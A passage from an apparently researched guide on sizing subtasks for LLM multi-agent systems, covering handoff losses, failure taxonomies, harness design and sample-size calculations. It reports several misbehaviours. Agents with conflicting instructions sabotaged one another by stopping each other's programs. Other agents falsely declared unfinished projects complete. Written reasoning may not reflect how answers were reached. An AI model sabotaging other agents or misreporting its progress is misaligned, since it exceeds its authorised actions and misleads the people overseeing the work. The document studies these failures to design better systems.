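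When the two sizes differ, the designer often doesn't need to choose between them. Software can start a fresh agent after every five transactions and show the reviewer a whole day at a time. It can also list transactions one by one if the reviewer prefers. Having each agent handle only one transaction would produce the same list, but the extra handoffs would make a correct ledger much less likely.

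Dividing only the written record works if the reviewer can check each result against something outside the record, such as a bank entry or a source. It works less well if the reviewer has to rely on the agent's reasoning, because the steps the agent writes down may not be the ones that produced the answer. In that case, doing the subtasks in separate contexts may be worth some loss of accuracy.

How much accuracy it is acceptable to lose by dividing work depends on how many more errors people catch as a result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured accuracies of 86.0 per cent for ordinary reasoning and 81.8 per cent for separate contexts. A reviewer who corrects every error they catch and never changes a right answer would raise the accuracy of ordinary reasoning to 88.8 per cent by catching 20 per cent of its errors. With separate contexts, the same reviewer would exceed that figure by catching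 more than about 38 per cent of the errors, and would reach 94.5 per cent by catching 70 per cent. If reviewers tend to accept whatever the model wrote, as they seem to have done in Shi and colleagues' experiment, dividing the work only lowers accuracy.

The designer can measure these rates by planting mistakes in finished work, dividing it into parts of several sizes, and giving reviewers the flawed parts mixed with sound ones. Some mistakes should be local, such as a wrong sum. Others should be noticeable only to a reviewer who considers the purpose of the task, such as a correct answer to the wrong question. Reviewers will probably miss more local mistakes as the parts get larger, and more of the others as the parts get smaller. The number of sound parts they reject also matters, as does the time they take, since a reviewer who catches every mistake but spends ten minutes on each part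 may be too slow to check more than a small sample.

Repeating the original question in every part is a simple way to keep the purpose clear without making the parts larger. Wu and colleagues tried this to get their book summaries to answer questions. When they included the question at every stage, 29 of 100 final summaries contained a correct answer, compared with 10 of 100 without it. The sample was small, and the model had to process the whole book again for each question.

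Some questions can't be answered by checking parts separately, however clearly each part is labelled. For those, the planner should add a subtask in which one person gets all the material and answers the original question. In the gardening conversation, that person would read the full transcript and say whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious before seeing the model's answer.

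## Recognising subtasks that are too large or too small

A carefully calculated subtask size can still be wrong, and a size that worked can stop working when the designer changes the model. The agent's logs usually contain signs of this. Each sign has more than one possible cause, so the table includes a test to run before changing the size.

| Subtasks may be | Sign in the log | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
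|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | The agent stops following early instructions | The instructions are far back, or a summary left them out | Repeat them beside the current step | If that works, keep repeating them; if not, hand off sooner |
| Too large | Reasoning or tool calls per step keep rising | The agent has more text to search, or later steps are harder | Give a late step to a fresh agent with a correct note | If the effort falls, hand off before the rise begins; if not, make the step easier |
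| Too large | The same mistake keeps returning | Mistakes in the context, or a step the model can't do | Correct the history and let the agent continue | If it recovers, restart from corrected records; if not, use a better model or a program |
| Too large | The agent runs out of context, or declares the job finished too early | One subtask covers too much | Give the remaining work to a fresh agent | Smaller subtasks, and a list of unfinished items that a program checks |
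| Too small | Notes take more tokens than the work | Every handoff has a fixed cost | Merge neighbouring subtasks on a sample of tasks | Keep them merged if success holds up |
| Too small | New agents reopen files that the last agent read | The note lacks something | Give the next agent the full log | If the rereading stops, add the missing details to the note, or merge if it gets too long |
| Too small | Two agents do the same work | Nobody assigned it, or the assignments overlap | Assign each item to one agent | If agents still overlap, merge their subtasks |
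| Too small | Finished pieces contradict one another | Several agents each made a decision that affects them all | Settle the decision first and include it in every assignment | If the pieces still clash, give them to one agent |

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59 per cent of failed runs but 71 per cent of successful ones, perhaps because some repetition is a normal part of exploring. Long notes can also mislead. On the shortest ledgers, the chain of agents wrote twice as much as the single agent but did better.

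Designers also can't rely on error messages to find the failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any. Models asked why a run failed also disagreed with each other, even when given the same output and the correct answer. A person should therefore read some of the logs.

Fifty failed runs may be enough for a first look. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad kinds of failure and 11 narrower ones, and samples of 50 were enough to find every kind. But a sample that small gives only rough frequencies. A kind of failure that appears in 5 of 50 logs could make up anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent of failed runs.

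The designer then has to find the step that caused each failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes a tool for this that was trained on runs researchers had replayed with changes or with deliberate mistakes added. The tests in the table apply the same idea by hand. The designer changes one thing, runs the rest again and checks whether the failure disappears.

### Duplicated work and scattered facts

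Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work, because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work named "mvp-game-loop".

Anthropic also varied the number of agents from 10 to 80 and measured what share of their proposed changes ended up in the shared program. The share fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well while also working on other agents' files. Few conflicts can therefore mean either that the agents coordinate well or that they hardly work together. These agents largely chose their own work,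 so the experiment is better evidence for assigning tasks clearly than for any particular subtask size.

Splitting relevant facts among agents can do more damage than duplicating work. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. When the results of subtasks contradict each other, giving one agent all the material is therefore a good way to test whether the split caused the problem, and may also fix it.

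### Which failures a change of size can cure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups, that several later papers use. To develop the list, expert annotators read 150 logs and described what went wrong, without starting from fixed categories. Three annotators then independently labelled batches of five logs, refining the definitions after each round until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The team then used a language model to label more than 1,600 logs from seven multi-agent systems.

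| Group | Share of all failures | A change of size might help | A change of size is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%) | Not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting off the task (7.4%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), not asking when something is unclear (6.8%) |
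| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early (6.2%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) |

These are shares of all failures, and one run can contain several failures. When He counted runs instead, 58.1 per cent had at least one system design failure, 53.3 per cent had at least one failure between agents, and 55.2 per cent had at least one failure in checking.

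Cemri and colleagues didn't vary subtask size, so the last two columns are an inference from their definitions. On that inference, changing subtask size could help with at most about half the failures. The true share is probably much smaller, because an agent can repeat a step or ignore a requirement even in a short context. Lost conversation history is a reason to use smaller subtasks or better notes, whereas withheld information is a reason to merge subtasks.

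Cemri and colleagues tried their remedies on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of employees in a software company. With the same underlying model, defining those roles more clearly raised success on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and checking the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points.

Training models to communicate better also does not prevent many failures. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), such training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8 to 62.0 per cent, while the share with specification and system design failures stayed at about 88 per cent. All three models were small, and another model labelled the failures.

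Changing the size of subtasks won't help if the agents' instructions conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents began to sabotage one another, for example by stopping the others' programs. To avoid this, somebody has to choose one language before the work starts.

### Why a new model needs a different size

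A new model can change both the handoff loss and the slope of the degradation curve. If only the curve flattens, subtasks should be larger, but if the handoff loss falls by the same factor, the best size stays the same. A better model is therefore not always a reason to make subtasks larger, though often the task no longer has to be divided at all, as the 45 per cent threshold also suggests.

Anthropic's engineers have described removing divisions of work from a coding harness, the software around a model, as their models improved. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) introduced a harness for building programs too large for one context window. According to a summary of that post, agents had tried to build everything at once and run out of context halfway, and later agents had seen the partial work and declared the project finished.

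The solution was to have one agent turn the request into a list of features and a series of fresh agents build them one at a time. According to notes on a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), the agents passed on the feature list showing which features had passed their tests, a progress file, the saved versions of the code and a startup script.

In March 2026, Anthropic described two later versions in *Harness design for long-running application development*:

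| Model | Context | How the agent built the program | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | A fresh agent for each session | One feature at a time | None |
| Opus 4.5 | One session, compacted automatically | One feature at a time | After each feature |
| Opus 4.6 | One session, compacted automatically | Without a fixed division | At the end |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish when it neared what it took to be its context limit, even after compaction, so it needed fresh contexts. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the handoffs to fresh agents as "dead weight" for that model. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into features, and the agent worked coherently for over two hours on a music-making program.

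The harness kept its planner and final check. Without the planner, the agent built a program with fewer features. The check still found serious gaps in the music program, including a record button that didn't record anything. But on easier tasks, Opus 4.6 did well enough that the check wasn't worth running.

These are one engineer's judgements of a few programs, and the main examples for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were different programs. The judgements show that a newer model could manage without the division, but they don't measure whether it did better without it. The engineer's method of removing one part at a time is still worth copying, because an earlier attempt to remove many at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered.

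### Folding subagents back into the main agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) extends this advice to companies with many subagents. It recommends moving planners, specialists and routers (which decide which agent should handle a request) into the main agent, unless there is a specific reason not to. The main agent would instead use skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other material, each for one kind of job. The agent always sees a short description of each skill, but loads the instructions only when it needs them.

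Anthropic compared designs "across several enterprise deployments" and found that a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than either a single agent with every instruction in one prompt or a main agent with subagents. The agent with skills was often cheaper and faster too. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents in a customer-facing service, which slowed the service down and made it hard to keep a consistent style. Anthropic also finds that companies often give each team its own subagent, so the divisions follow the organisation chart instead of the work.

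*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) gives a plausible reason for the result of the comparison. A customer returning a purchase may need an agent that knows the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue. If a separate subagent handles each of these, the main agent has to keep passing information between them, and each handoff can lose some of it.

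But the comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and developed the skills format it recommends. The September guide gives no scores, number of deployments or measure of uncertainty, so outsiders cannot tell how large or consistent the advantage was. The wording also changed from "consistently" in September to "frequently" in October.

Anthropic gives three reasons to keep subagents:

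- the single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up
- several tasks can run in parallel, in fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards
- the single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

These reasons apply to many good uses of subagents. For example, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes an agent adding a feature to a large program that needs to know how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can find out without knowing about the rest of the project.

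### The same instructions in one context or two

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice more directly by running the same skills in two ways. The main agent either loaded the instructions into its own context and followed them, or sent the job to a subagent that started with those instructions.

The tasks came from SkillsBench, a set of 87 long tasks with skills written by people. Most of these skills contained useful knowledge but didn't specify what information the job needed or what it should produce. For every model, loading their instructions into the main context worked at least as well as using subagents.

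The researchers then had AI models write new skills based on successful runs. Each skill gave a procedure and stated its inputs and outputs. One takes a security scan report, the required severity level and the columns wanted, and returns a list of vulnerabilities with eight named fields. With these skills, subagents did better than the single agent, and smaller models gained the most.

Subagents also coped better when the researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the context. For stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, using subagents shortened the longest context that any one agent handled on over 80 per cent of tasks. But subagents used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information to them. The researchers didn't equalise the budgets, so part of the subagents' advantage may come from the extra computation.

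The new skills may also make subagents look more effective than they would be in practice. The researchers designed them to suit subagents and built them from successful runs, so they could make skills for only 64 of the 87 tasks. A company that writes skills for new work won't have solved the same tasks beforehand.

The two sources agree that loosely written skills work better in the main context and that subagents add overhead. They disagree about skills with clear inputs and outputs. Shazal and Koen argue that skills control the context about as well as subagents and avoid the losses at handoffs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that loading a skill makes an overfull context worse, and that a self-contained procedure should run separately. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. A conversation with a shopper keeps returning to the same facts, while turning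 a scan report into a list needs only the report and a few settings.

In a further test by Piriyakulkij and colleagues with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the best results came from a mixed design in which the main agent chose which skill to use and a subagent carried it out. This fits Anthropic's advice to fold routers into the main agent, but it keeps more of the specialists. A designer can find out which design suits a particular system by running the same skills both ways with the same budget.

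### Retuning after a change of model

Suppose a designer has been splitting ledgers of 100 transactions into subtasks of five and now switches to a better model. The designer takes new measurements and finds a handoff loss of 0.014 and a loss per step of 0.0003 + 0.00000025c, where c is the number of tokens in the context. With 400 tokens per transaction, the formula gives a best size of √(0.028/0.0001), or about 17 transactions.

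The designer should test sizes that are far apart, because sizes near the best one give almost the same result. Here are the predictions for the old size, one near the new estimate, and no division, with the instructions and notes the same length as before:

| Transactions per subtask | Predicted success | Input tokens per ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 0.25 million |
| 20 | 80% | 0.54 million |
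| 100 | 57% | 2.12 million |

All three versions then work on the same ledgers with the same limit, say 2.2 million tokens each. The versions with smaller subtasks can use their leftover tokens for checks and retries, so they may succeed more often than predicted. If cost matters more than the number of tokens, the designer should give each version the same limit in money. Shazal and Koen put the price of cached input at a tenth of the normal price, so one long context can cost much less than its token count suggests.

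To tell 70 from 80 per cent success, the usual formula for the number of runs at each size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. Testing three sizes takes about 870 runs, or about 1,170 (390 at each size) after correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm when every pair is compared. If two sizes were compared with only 30 runs each, the worse one would come out ahead about one time in seven.

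Testing every subtask size on the same ledgers can reduce the number of ledgers needed, because the designer can compare results ledger by ledger. If the two sizes give different results on only 20 per cent of ledgers, about 155 different ledgers are enough to compare them. Running 15 ledgers ten times each provides much less information, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a ledger.

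The test can't distinguish between sizes with nearly equal success rates. For this model, the formula predicts 78 per cent success with ten transactions per subtask and 80 per cent with twenty, and confirming such a small difference would take thousands of runs. In that case, the designer should choose the size that costs less to run, which here is ten, and use the remaining effort to read the failed runs.
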